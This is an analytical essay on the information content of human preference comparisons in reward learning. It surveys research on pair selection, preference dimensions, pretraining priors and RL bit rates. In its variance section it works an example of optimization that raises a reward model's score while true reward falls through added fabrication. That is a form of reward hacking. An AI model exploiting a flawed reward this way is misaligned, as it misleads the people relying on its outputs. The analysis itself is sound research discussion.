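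Some theoretical work selects comparisons to improve a system's performance rather than to learn the reward completely. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a mutual-information term to the expected reward and maximizes the sum. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) directs comparisons toward the differences in reward that matter most for improving the system. Under either approach, a developer can leave some weights undetermined if they don't affect which outputs are best. But the weights that matter can change during training. Before the robot began to spin, few comparisons of ordinary reaching attempts would have seemed to depend on how the reward treats very fast spinning.

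### What selection cannot supply

Expected information gain depends on the candidates the learner considers. If none of them includes an attribute, their predictions cannot differ because of it, so its calculated gain is zero however much it matters to people. Tien and colleagues trained a reward model for the feeding task without information about where the food went. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the reward model had this information. In the scratching task, the reward model had all the necessary measurements but did not learn to combine them to identify a successful scratch. Performance improved sharply when the experimenters added successful scratches as a separate feature.

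The learner also needs outputs that differ on the dimension it is meant to learn. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a serious fault, and the system chooses each pair from sixteen responses to a prompt. Only about 320 of 200,000 prompts would then produce a response with the fault that could be used in a comparison.

New outputs do not always solve the problem either. In each round, Tien and colleagues sampled ten attempts from the latest robot, labeled every pair among them and every pair with the earlier attempts, and continued training. After 50 rounds, the reward model had very low test error, but the robot still performed poorly. They call this exploration preliminary, and they did not select pairs by information gain.

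A well-chosen pair is also useless if raters cannot see the difference, as Xing's model of limited attention implies. It can even mislead the learner. Suppose two candidates differ on how much a subtle factual error matters, and they predict 90 and 10 percent chances that the rater will pick the accurate answer. The learner expects to gain 0.53 bits from the comparison. If raters don't notice the error and choose at random, a single choice still leaves the learner 90 percent sure of one candidate. If raters usually choose the more fluent answer, and that answer contains the error, more labels make the learner more confident of the wrong conclusion.

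Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating people's reliability harms reward learning much more than underestimating it. They prove that when someone makes a mistake, that choice becomes exponentially less probable under the true reward as the assumed reliability rises. They recommend first measuring reliability by having people give feedback according to a reward function the experimenters specify, and erring on the low side when no accurate estimate is available. If raters judge tone well but overlook factual errors, a single estimate of reliability would still not capture that difference.

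## How many dimensions have been found in preference data

Most studies have found between about ten and a hundred dimensions in existing collections of comparisons, but they do not all count the same thing. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences, the ways in which paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict people's choices. Other studies count the directions in which people differ from one another.

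### Directions and features

PCA is a simple way to count the ways responses differ. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied it to 550,000 pairs from a mixture of datasets that includes HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They used an existing reward model to turn each response into a list of 2,048 or 4,096 internal features, then subtracted the rejected response's list from the chosen one's. PCA ranked directions by how much these differences vary along them. They then used each of the top 100 directions as a separate reward model and called these decomposed reward models.

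With features from a small reward model based on Gemma, the top direction was right 73.5 percent of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A single set of weights trained on the same pairs scored 73.3 percent. Lower-ranked directions did better on some attributes. On a test of humor, the tenth direction was right 96 percent of the time, while the trained weights were right 69 percent of the time. Picking the best of 100 directions on a small test inflates the score, but not by enough to explain this gap. With 80 examples, the best of 100 random guessers would be right about 64 percent of the time.

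Luo and colleagues then fitted the 100 directions to each of five attributes, such as humor or scientific rigor, giving more weight to directions that predicted five sample choices well. Average accuracy rose from 71 to 90 percent, compared with 85 percent for 100 random directions fitted the same way. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 100 directions, and they suggest that the most meaningful ones are among the first 100. This is weak evidence that preferences have about 100 dimensions, because a handful of examples is too few to identify which of several hundred directions matter.

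PCA also makes almost no use of people's choices. If a rater had picked the other response, the difference would have had the opposite sign, which doesn't affect PCA unless the analyst first subtracts the average difference. Raters who chose at random would therefore have produced much the same directions. Luo and colleagues motivate PCA with an approximation to Bradley-Terry training, but its unspecified constant is negative, so the approximation does not favor the directions with the most variance. Their 100 directions describe the responses, and only the tests on labeled examples connect them to preferences.

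Movva and colleagues looked for differences that people can name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a fixed set.

1. They turned each response into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model and subtracted one response's list from the other's.
2. They trained the autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair.
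3. A language model described each feature after seeing five pairs in which it was strong. They kept a description only if it predicted the feature's value in other pairs.
4. A regression estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant.

They analyzed seven datasets this way, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They measured prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The 32 features averaged 0.672 and a reward model averaged 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Larger sets of features were more redundant and barely improved prediction. Across five of the datasets, 47 of a possible 160 features significantly predicted choices, or about nine per dataset. The other third of the reward model's improvement could come from many weaker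 features, or from a few that the autoencoder cannot represent.

### Reasons and principles

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, counted reasons for preferences instead of directions. They gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and the users' choices, and asked it to infer why each user preferred the winner. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that occurred in at least 1 percent of the comparisons. The most common were clarity (48 percent of comparisons), thoroughness (39 percent) and accuracy (29 percent).

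These 21 categories cover more than 89 percent of the 4,469 inferred preferences. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe this figure as the share of variation in preferences across individuals that the categories capture, but their analysis does not compare individuals with one another. The figure also does not measure how many choices the categories predict. The researchers prompted for stylistic reasons as well, which left less room for moral ones. Some categories are much broader than a single attribute. Clarity, for example, includes 474 of the original preferences, among them "situational awareness".

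Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the categories by asking 50 people to look at comparisons and pick likely reasons for the original users' choices from a list. The participants selected "other reason(s)" 8.35 percent of the time, and the researchers conclude that the categories cover more than 90 percent of real human preferences. But the participants were explaining strangers' choices, and it is easier to accept a plausible reason on a list than to think of a missing one.

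An earlier approach treats the count as a problem of compression. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles, which they call a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce people's choices. If c is the constitution and n the most principles allowed, they seek

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(\text{people's choices},\ \text{model's choices given } c\big) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n$$

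The algorithm has a language model propose principles that would explain each choice, such as preferring the more polite response. It then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each principle favors the response that people chose. The principles that do so most often become the constitution.

Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs in which four people judged each pair. On the original labels, the model did about as well with a constitution as without one, because its default choices already matched most of the raters' choices. They then reversed every label, so that the model's default choices would usually be wrong. With a constitution derived from 324 of the pairs, the model matched 61 percent of the reversed labels on the other 324, compared with 34 percent without one.

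That is a large improvement, but the constitution captures little of the information in the labels. Predictions that are right 61 percent of the time save about 0.035 bits per label, or 11 bits over the 324 test labels. A sentence as long as the instruction about the grieving woman takes about 500 bits to store. An even shorter instruction, to reverse the unaided model's verdicts, would have worked better, matching about 66 percent of the labels. Findeis and colleagues call their constitutions a lossy compression. They add that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that raters may not have used any of the principles.

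These studies find few dimensions partly because of the researchers' settings. Vodrahalli and colleagues drop categories that occur in fewer than 1 percent of comparisons, and Findeis and colleagues by default drop principles that apply to fewer than 10 percent. Either rule would drop a difference in religious language that appears in one pair in a thousand, however much it matters to the people concerned. The number found also depends on the method. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as the algorithm of Findeis and colleagues, which missed, for example, Chatbot Arena users' strong tendency to vote against responses that refuse a request.

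### Differences between people

To measure how people differ, researchers fit a separate reward for each person but require everyone to share a few directions. *LoRe* (2025), whose name stands for low-rank reward modeling, gives person i the reward

$$r_i(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\big(v_k \cdot e(y)\big)$$

where e(y) is a reward model's list of internal features for output y. The K directions v_k are the same for everyone, and w_ik is the weight that person i gives to direction k. With 4,096 features and K = 8, a new person requires only eight weights instead of 4,096. *LoRe* reports that this consistently adapted to new users better than earlier methods.

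Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in LoRe's published code. It stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected ones, so a reward model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. After they corrected this, accuracy on new pairs fell from about 98 to about 59 percent, the same as the original reward model's. They report that LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected the published accuracies. The published comparisons with other methods are therefore unreliable until someone repeats them with corrected data. The error also made all the shared directions converge on the one that detected the punctuation, so the very low measured dimension was unrelated to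 people's preferences.

Reward Basis Decomposition keeps the shared directions but splits each person's weights into a population average and a personal deviation from it. Setting every deviation to zero gives everyone the same reward function, so comparing the model with and without the deviations shows how much they help. Unlike LoRe, Reward Basis Decomposition allows negative weights, so a direction that raises the reward for one person can lower it for another.

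Eldagla and colleagues applied it to 200 people from Community Alignment, the dataset behind the five-country study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, with a median of 225 pairs per person. The full model predicted about 67 percent of new choices, compared with 64 percent for the original reward model. The whole gain came from the population average, since setting the personal terms to zero changed accuracy by only −0.0007, plus or minus 0.0019. This result held when they removed the penalty on personal terms and when they included only people with at least 250 pairs. For 60 new people, fitting personal terms to five pairs lowered accuracy from 66.6 to 65.4 percent, and even 50 pairs gave no improvement. They also analyzed 1,029 participants in PRISM, a collection of value-laden conversations with people from 75 countries, and found that a person's own fitted reward predicted their choices no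 better than another person's did.

The method was tested on 60 simulated people with known, often opposing preferences to see whether it could detect differences at all. The reward fitted to a simulated person predicted that person's preferences more accurately than a reward fitted to another, by 40 percentage points on average. When a preference was planted in the PRISM data, with two groups of people taking opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent.

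These controls show that the method can find strong, opposed preferences. In the simulated population, a single shared direction with positive or negative personal weights gave 89 percent accuracy, so these people differed mostly in which side they took on one axis. The planted preference was also strong. The two responses differed along its direction by half the length of a typical full difference, whereas a difference spread evenly over 4,096 features would have only about 1/64 of its length along each one.

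Real people may differ in subtler ways. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out weaker preferences or ones that the reward model encodes differently. Training used about 60 percent of each person's pairs, or about 135 for a typical person in Community Alignment. The rule that squared error is about d/(n p(1 − p)) gives a combined error of about 0.55 for eight weights estimated from 135 pairs at p = 0.73, when the true weights have length 1. Personal deviations much smaller than that would be hard to detect.

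Movva and colleagues found a small difference in the same dataset by looking at one feature at a time. People varied most in whether they wanted paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Fitting a personal weight for this feature alone, from up to 16 conversations per person, improved the AUC on new choices by up to 1.1 percent. This approach may have succeeded because estimating one weight takes far less data than estimating eight, though the two studies also used different features and different groups of people. Neither study found a large gain from personalizing rewards on this dataset, even though its raters often disagree.

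### Simple values, similar pairs or inattentive raters

A low number of dimensions could mean that people's values are simple. It could also mean that the compared responses varied in only a few ways, or that raters attended to only a few of the differences.

The best evidence supports the explanation that the pairs varied in few ways. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the responses they compared were generated differently. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and Movva and colleagues found that they differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's responses came from prompting one model for four responses with diverse values. These differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or offered practical steps instead of advice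 about mindset. The features people could express preferences about therefore depended on how the responses were generated. Vodrahalli and colleagues give a similar explanation for the prominence of clarity and accuracy in Chatbot Arena, where visitors often compared weak models with strong ones on technical questions.

Some findings fit the idea that values are simple. Movva and colleagues found that people preferred direct answers and structured formatting across datasets, and that using more than 32 features hardly improved prediction. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment participants in half, a reward fitted to one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as a reward fitted to that other half. But some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and less likely in HH-RLHF.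 Chatbot Arena users tended to choose responses that complied with harmful requests, while HH-RLHF annotators preferred refusals. Describing when people welcome a joke takes more information than a single weight on humor, so a short list of features for each dataset does not amount to a short description of values.

Inattention is the least tested of the three explanations. In Movva and colleagues' data, fewer than a third of the possible features significantly predicted choices. Raters may have missed the others, or noticed them and not cared. Some Community Alignment participants wrote down why they preferred a response. Of these explanations, 60 percent matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33 percent matched at least one of four inactive features. Raters noticed some of the differences, then, but this comparison cannot show what they overlooked. A better test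 would have people judge the same pairs again with more time and help. If more features then predicted their choices, inattention would explain why those features did not predict choices the first time.

The features a method uses can also limit how many dimensions it finds. Movva and colleagues note that text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, so correctness probably could not have appeared among their 32 features even if raters had checked every fact. Eldagla and colleagues looked at how a reward model represents eleven named concepts, including safety, helpfulness and creativity. By one measure, the eleven amounted to about 3.5 independent directions. The directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, so a method that only reweights the reward model's features could hardly separate them.

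### Variance and importance

Studies of dimension often report how much variance a set of directions explains. Suppose the compared responses differ on attribute j by an amount x_j that varies independently of the other attributes, and the attribute's true weight is w_j. Three different quantities could then describe how important it is:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_j), \qquad w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j), \qquad |w_j|\,R_j$$

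PCA on the responses measures Var(x_j), which is how much the responses differ in attribute j. w_j² Var(x_j) measures how much the attribute contributes to differences in reward between the compared responses, and therefore to people's choices. |w_j| R_j measures how much an optimized AI system can change the reward through the attribute, where R_j is how far the system can move the attribute.

Suppose responses differ in formatting with a standard deviation of 1 and in fabricated facts with a standard deviation of 0.1. People give formatting a weight of 1 and fabrication a weight of −3. Formatting then accounts for 99 percent of the variance in the responses and 92 percent of the variance in reward. If both differences follow bell curves and raters never err, a reward model that considers only formatting picks the right response in about 91 percent of pairs. Now suppose optimization produces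 an output with 2 more units of formatting and 1 more unit of fabrication. The reward model's score rises by 2, but the true reward falls by 1.

The variance that dimensions explain is a poor guide even to how well they predict choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing each of two options and condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as social harmony and privacy for moral dilemmas. The model then judged which options scored higher on each dimension, and the paper used these judgments to find the corresponding directions in a space of 4,096 text features. The table compares the variance these directions explain with the maximum possible for the same number of directions, which PCA achieves. The PCA figures are calculated from ratios reported in the paper.

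| Options | Directions | Variance explained, named directions | Variance explained, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15% | 26% |
| Movies | 10 | 15% | 31% |
| Wines | 15 | 17% | 32% |
| Responses from language models | 15 | 6% | 43% |

About 450 people made 20 choices each between actions in moral dilemmas, and about 450 others chose between movies. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights for each person. The named directions predicted choices better than the PCA directions for dilemmas and about equally well for movies, although the named directions explained much less variance. They were more accurate than ten random directions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. These results don't show that people judge dilemmas on only ten dimensions, because the researchers set the number at ten and 20 choices are too few to fit many more.

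Luo and colleagues also found that a direction with less variance than many others can be the most useful for predicting a particular judgment. With a larger reward model based on Llama, the direction that best predicted judgments of linguistic creativity ranked thirty-eighth by variance.

A feature can also matter a lot for safety with little effect on average accuracy. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which users had most clearly favored an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46 percent on the safety part of a test, up from 9 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent. The model's accuracy on the other parts, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

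Very different weights can even produce similar predictions. Eldagla and colleagues split their Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted a reward to each. The two rewards were nearly equal in accuracy, and their scores had a correlation of 0.92, but their weights pointed about 68 degrees apart. The weights differed mostly in directions along which the compared responses varied little. An AI system optimized to maximize one of the rewards could move its outputs a long way in those directions.

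## How pretraining reduces what comparisons must supply

Most of the requirements calculated so far assume a learner that considers every reward function of a given kind equally likely before it sees a comparison. Developers rarely start from such a learner, because they build reward models on language models already trained to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. This pretraining creates a prior that makes some reward functions far more probable than others. The strongest reply to the argument is that, because of this prior, the labels have fewer bits left to supply, even if the calculated number of bits per label is correct.

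### Priors measured in bits

Suppose a learner gives the right reward function a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰, before it sees any comparisons. Bayes' rule then updates the odds with each choice c_i that a rater makes:

$$\log_2(\text{odds after}) = \log_2(\text{odds before}) + \sum_i \log_2 \frac{P(c_i \mid \text{right function})}{P(c_i \mid \text{the others})}$$

Each term in the sum is the evidence from one comparison, in bits. The odds start at 1 to 1,023, so 10 bits of evidence make them about even, and another 4 bits raise them to about 16 to 1. In general, a hypothesis with prior probability 2⁻ᵇ needs about b bits of evidence to reach even odds, and a few more before the learner can rely on it.

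Suppose the other candidates, taken together, give each answer in a pair a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and the rater picks the better answer 73 percent of the time. A correct choice then adds 0.55 bits and a mistaken one subtracts 0.89. The average gain is 0.16 bits per label, so 10 bits require about 63 labels.

The code with the shortest average length uses about b bits to describe something with prior probability 2⁻ᵇ, so likely things get short descriptions and unlikely things get long ones. The comparisons therefore have to supply only K(V | M), the description length of someone's values for a receiver that already has the pretrained model M, rather than the full description length K(V).

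### Learning to reward considerate replies

Suppose raters consistently prefer the more considerate of two replies, and a learner can already tell considerate behavior from inconsiderate behavior in most situations. "Considerate" is one of a million concepts the learner could reward. If it starts out treating them all as equally likely, identifying the right one takes 20 bits, or about 125 labels. If it starts out giving "considerate" a 1 percent chance, because people often want that from an assistant, it needs only 6.6 bits, or about 42 labels.

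A second learner lacks the concept and has to construct it from things like word counts and punctuation. It must learn that a reminder can be considerate before a deadline but tactless after a funeral, and that silence is sometimes kinder than advice. If a full account of such cases filled ten pages of 2,000 characters each, it would take 160,000 bits to store. A million labels could supply that at 0.16 bits each. This understates the task, because the learner would also have to learn the words the account is written in.

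The first learner still needs pairs that separate "considerate" from similar concepts such as "polite" and "deferential". Being able to identify what people call considerate also doesn't make a model behave that way, since the same model can identify what people call cruel. The comparisons have to specify which concept the model should follow, which can take little information even when the concept is complicated.

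In constitutional AI, a model judges outputs by a short list of written principles. A model that understands the word "considerate" can follow the instruction "prefer the more considerate reply" however many dimensions consideration has. The method could therefore succeed even if values have many dimensions, although *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* suggests that it works better than people expected because they have few. A short list of principles is evidence that K(V | M) is small, but K(V) could still be very large.

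### Measuring what remains to be learned

Nobody has measured K(V | M) for human values, but researchers have estimated the corresponding quantity for simpler tasks. Their work grew out of a dispute about the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2023 after training a pretrained model to follow instructions well with only 1,000 examples. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more examples than that.

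Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame part of the dispute on undefined terms such as "knowledge", and replace them with a measurable quantity. In their framework, a task T consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule that scores each answer. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that achieves an average score of at least δ:

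$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the same minimum for programs that can also read θ, the weights of a trained model. The difference between C(T_δ) and C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task. A program that solves 90 percent of school math problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would need code for interpreting English. With access to a language model, it could be very short. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many complex tasks of practical interest have low conditional complexity.

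No algorithm can compute this minimum, but every working program puts an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in three ways, each matching a kind of evidence that people had offered for the hypothesis.

| Method | What the program stores | Where it usually did best |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Compressed examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, to place before each question | Shortest programs |
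| Training on a subset | Compressed examples, on which the program trains the model before using it | Medium lengths |
| Adapters | Extra weights to add to the model | Longest programs |

For the first two methods, they compressed the examples with the language model itself, so text the model predicts well takes few bits. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds to each weight matrix the product of two much smaller ones. The length includes the program's Python code but not standard software libraries.

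The experiments tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, translation from English to French, and instructions with rules that software can check, such as writing only in lowercase. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2 percent. For translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On the checkable instructions, every model reached its best score with a program slightly longer than 10 million bits.

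The table converts these lengths into numbers of comparisons at 0.16 bits each, assuming no comparison repeats another. The 4-kilobyte row represents the "few kilobytes" that Vergara-Browne and colleagues say adaptation often requires.

| Adaptation | Program length | Equivalent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, Olmo3 7B, to 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 bits | 25,000 |
| Math, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2 percent | 4,358 bits | 27,000 |
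| A 4-kilobyte program | 32,000 bits | 200,000 |
| Math, Olmo3 32B, to 78.4 percent | 1.2 million bits (151 kB) | 7.5 million |
| Checkable instructions, best scores | just over 10 million bits | 63 million |

At this rate, the filtered HH-RLHF set supplies about 11,000 bits, which is more than the length of either half-kilobyte program but less than 4 kilobytes. A collection of 700,000 comparisons supplies at least that much. Code makes up most of the length of the shortest programs, since the script alone takes roughly 3,000 to 4,000 bits. That leaves about 400 to 1,400 bits for whatever the 4,358-bit program adds about math, which is equivalent to 2,500 to 8,800 comparisons.

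### How far these lengths carry over to values

All the lengths are upper limits, so someone may find shorter programs, which would strengthen the reply from pretraining. The tasks are a more serious limitation. A math answer is right or wrong, and software can check whether a response contains a comma. Nobody has a scoring rule for how well an output serves human values, so the same experiment isn't possible for them. Two of the tasks also have abundant examples on the internet, and people widely agree on what counts as success in them.

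The last few points of performance can also take many more bits. Raising Olmo3 32B's math score from 72.2 to 78.4 percent took a program about 280 times as long. If values work the same way, a few thousand bits might produce a system that acts well in ordinary conversations, but the rarer cases that worry Yudkowsky could take far more bits.

The measured length also covers only the finished program, not the search for it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had large training sets, including 395,000 math examples, and tried many settings to find their best programs. In principle, 400 bits of evidence can identify one program among 2⁴⁰⁰, but no computer could try them all. Reward-model training instead changes millions or billions of weights in small steps. In practice, the prior that matters is set by which reward functions this training tends to produce, and they may not be the ones with the shortest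 descriptions.

Further training before the comparisons can greatly shorten the remaining description. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models, where post-training means the later stages that turn a predictor of text into an assistant. With Olmo3 7B, no program they tried got more than 1.1 percent of the math problems right before pretraining, and the best got 67.6 percent after it. But reaching that score took 5 million bits, and SmolLM3's math score leveled off only at 50 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits hardly helped.

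Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could be partly because the post-training data for both models included training examples for the math and instruction tasks. Post-training also supplied a lot of other information. SmolLM3's used 37.5 billion distinct tokens (words and pieces of words). A developer who builds a reward model on a post-trained model may therefore need few comparisons partly because someone else has already taught that model which answers people like. For example, in the AlpacaEval test by Findeis and colleagues, a language model with no list of principles agreed with about two-thirds of the raters' choices.

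### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers poses a similar puzzle. A model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, software checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Like a comparison, each attempt supplies at most one bit of information, yet this training has produced large gains in math and programming.

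*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, tested how much capacity the learning requires. In one experiment, a Llama model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 math problems. At no more than one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. Training the smallest standard LoRA adapter, with 3 million weights, worked as well as training all eight billion of the model's weights. This fits the idea that the model had little to learn, but the test is loose because the adapter could hold 48 million bits at 16 bits per weight, 150 times what the rewards could supply. By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave it at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

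Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) ran a much tighter test in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a small set of numbers and used fixed random matrices to spread their effect across the whole model. Training 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent. Training used at most 90,000 attempts, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 numbers could store only 208.

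Imitating worked solutions did much worse at these sizes, reaching 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that training by imitation doesn't separate the features of a solution that matter from those that don't, so the model has to store both. A reward distinguishes success from failure, and features unrelated to success average out over many attempts. Comparisons could have the same advantage over demonstrations if raters respond to the differences that matter.

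Morris and colleagues theorize that 13 numbers can be enough because the model already has the knowledge and only needs to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. In their experiments, larger models needed smaller updates to get near their best performance. If this also holds for values, K(V | M) should shrink as pretrained models improve. However, the Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as the Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiments cover only math, and they leave open whether the findings extend to fields such as creative writing.

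### Cheap bits and relevant bits

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of its course. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens to get one bit of reward, or a million on tasks that take people hours. Reinforcement learning therefore provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation. At an estimated 3 bits per token, the 500-bit instruction about the grieving woman takes only about 40 bits, because a language model can predict much of its wording.

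Seeing the right answer yields at least as much information on average as seeing only whether an attempt passed, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether the attempt passed. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent and guesses each with that probability, seeing the right answer yields 1.49 bits on average and seeing only pass or fail yields 0.91. It is easy to get this comparison wrong by setting the figure for a single outcome against an average. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9. Learning that the right answer was the expected one yields −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, while a pass-or-fail result yields 0.47 bits, but the second figure is an average over both outcomes.

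Pretraining also helps a model learn more from each pass-or-fail result by making success more common. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts gains about 0.0002 bits per attempt on average, because it nearly always fails as expected. A model that succeeds half the time gains a full bit per attempt. Similarly, raters can efficiently teach a preference for considerate replies only if the model already produces some.

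One objection to the reply from pretraining is that it only moves the cost. This is correct, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove a version of it:

$$C(T_\delta) \le C(T_\delta \mid \theta) + K(\theta) + c$$

Here K(θ) is the description length of the model's weights and c is a constant. If a task is complex but becomes easy once the model is available, the weights must contain the missing information. Text is an abundant source of that information. Ord estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 3 × 10¹³ bits at 3 bits per token. That is about a million times as many bits as the 26 million curated comparisons in SynPref-40M could carry. Even if only one bit in a million concerned human values, the text would supply about as many bits about them as the comparisons could at most.

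Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty online comment, for example, has little value. Developers could also get more than one bit from an attempt by scoring partial success. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds despite its low information rate because it produces large gains in a narrow area. Game-playing systems trained this way became superhuman at one game without getting better at others. If he is right, comparisons about particular kinds of conversation may do little to change a model's behavior elsewhere, and its behavior in unfamiliar situations would depend mostly on pretraining.

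Beren Millidge gives a different explanation in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay he calls speculative. He argues that pretraining supplies many bits about predicting text, but most have little to do with succeeding at a given task and so act as noise. A reward supplies very few bits, but all of them concern the right objective. As evidence, he notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts supplies information on every token, yet works less well than rewarding success.

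Millidge accepts the argument about bits per sample. He argues that a few bits are enough only when the pretrained model needs to change little, and that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch. Earlier systems that learned Atari games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play, whereas people learn the same games in minutes because they already know how to see and act. Developers now often train a model on examples close to the behavior they want before rewarding it, so the rewards have less to change.

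When applied to human values, this reply depends on an assumption Millidge states in a footnote, that the reward is perfectly specified. A program that checks math answers comes close to meeting this assumption, but a reward model does not, because its scores are estimates from noisy comparisons, and whether they track what people value is in dispute. Millidge's essay therefore supports the claim that a small amount of correct feedback can redirect a capable model, but gives no reason to think that raters' feedback is correct. Scoring a billion more outputs with the same reward model also adds no information about people, because every score is computed from what the reward model has already learned.

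### When a model supplies the labels

The same limit applies to preference labels that language models produce. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which developers generate two outputs and ask a model which is better, often giving it criteria such as courtesy and clarity. They use model labels because human labels are expensive and inconsistent.

Let M be the labeling model, L its labels and V the values of the people concerned. If developers choose the pairs without regard to V, and the labels depend only on the model, the pairs and chance, then

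$$I(V; M, L) = I(V; M) + I(V; L \mid M) = I(V; M)$$

because the labels reveal nothing about V to someone who already has the model. A million of them pass on the labeling model's prior, including its mistakes. They can still be useful to a smaller model that lacks this prior, which is why training on them often works. In that case they transfer information about people from one model to another without adding any.

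Developers can add new information by giving the labeling model data from people. Liu and colleagues included up to eight labeled examples in each prompt, retrieved from their human-verified set, along with notes on matters such as how controversial the task was. Any new information about people in the resulting labels comes from those examples, the human-written parts of the guidelines, and any human labels in the original public data. Some of the labeling models could also search the web for facts. Facts help a judge who already values accuracy, but they don't show how much people value accuracy compared with kindness.

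A model's prior can also make a small number of human labels more useful. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier labels pairs using a language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation on HH-RLHF, a system trained on these labels with IPO, a relative of DPO, was preferred to one trained on 50,000 original labels in 76.2 percent of comparisons. With DPO, the original labels did better. The classifier's labels cannot contain more information about the raters than its training labels and the language model provide, but they can contain fewer random errors, to which some training methods are very sensitive.

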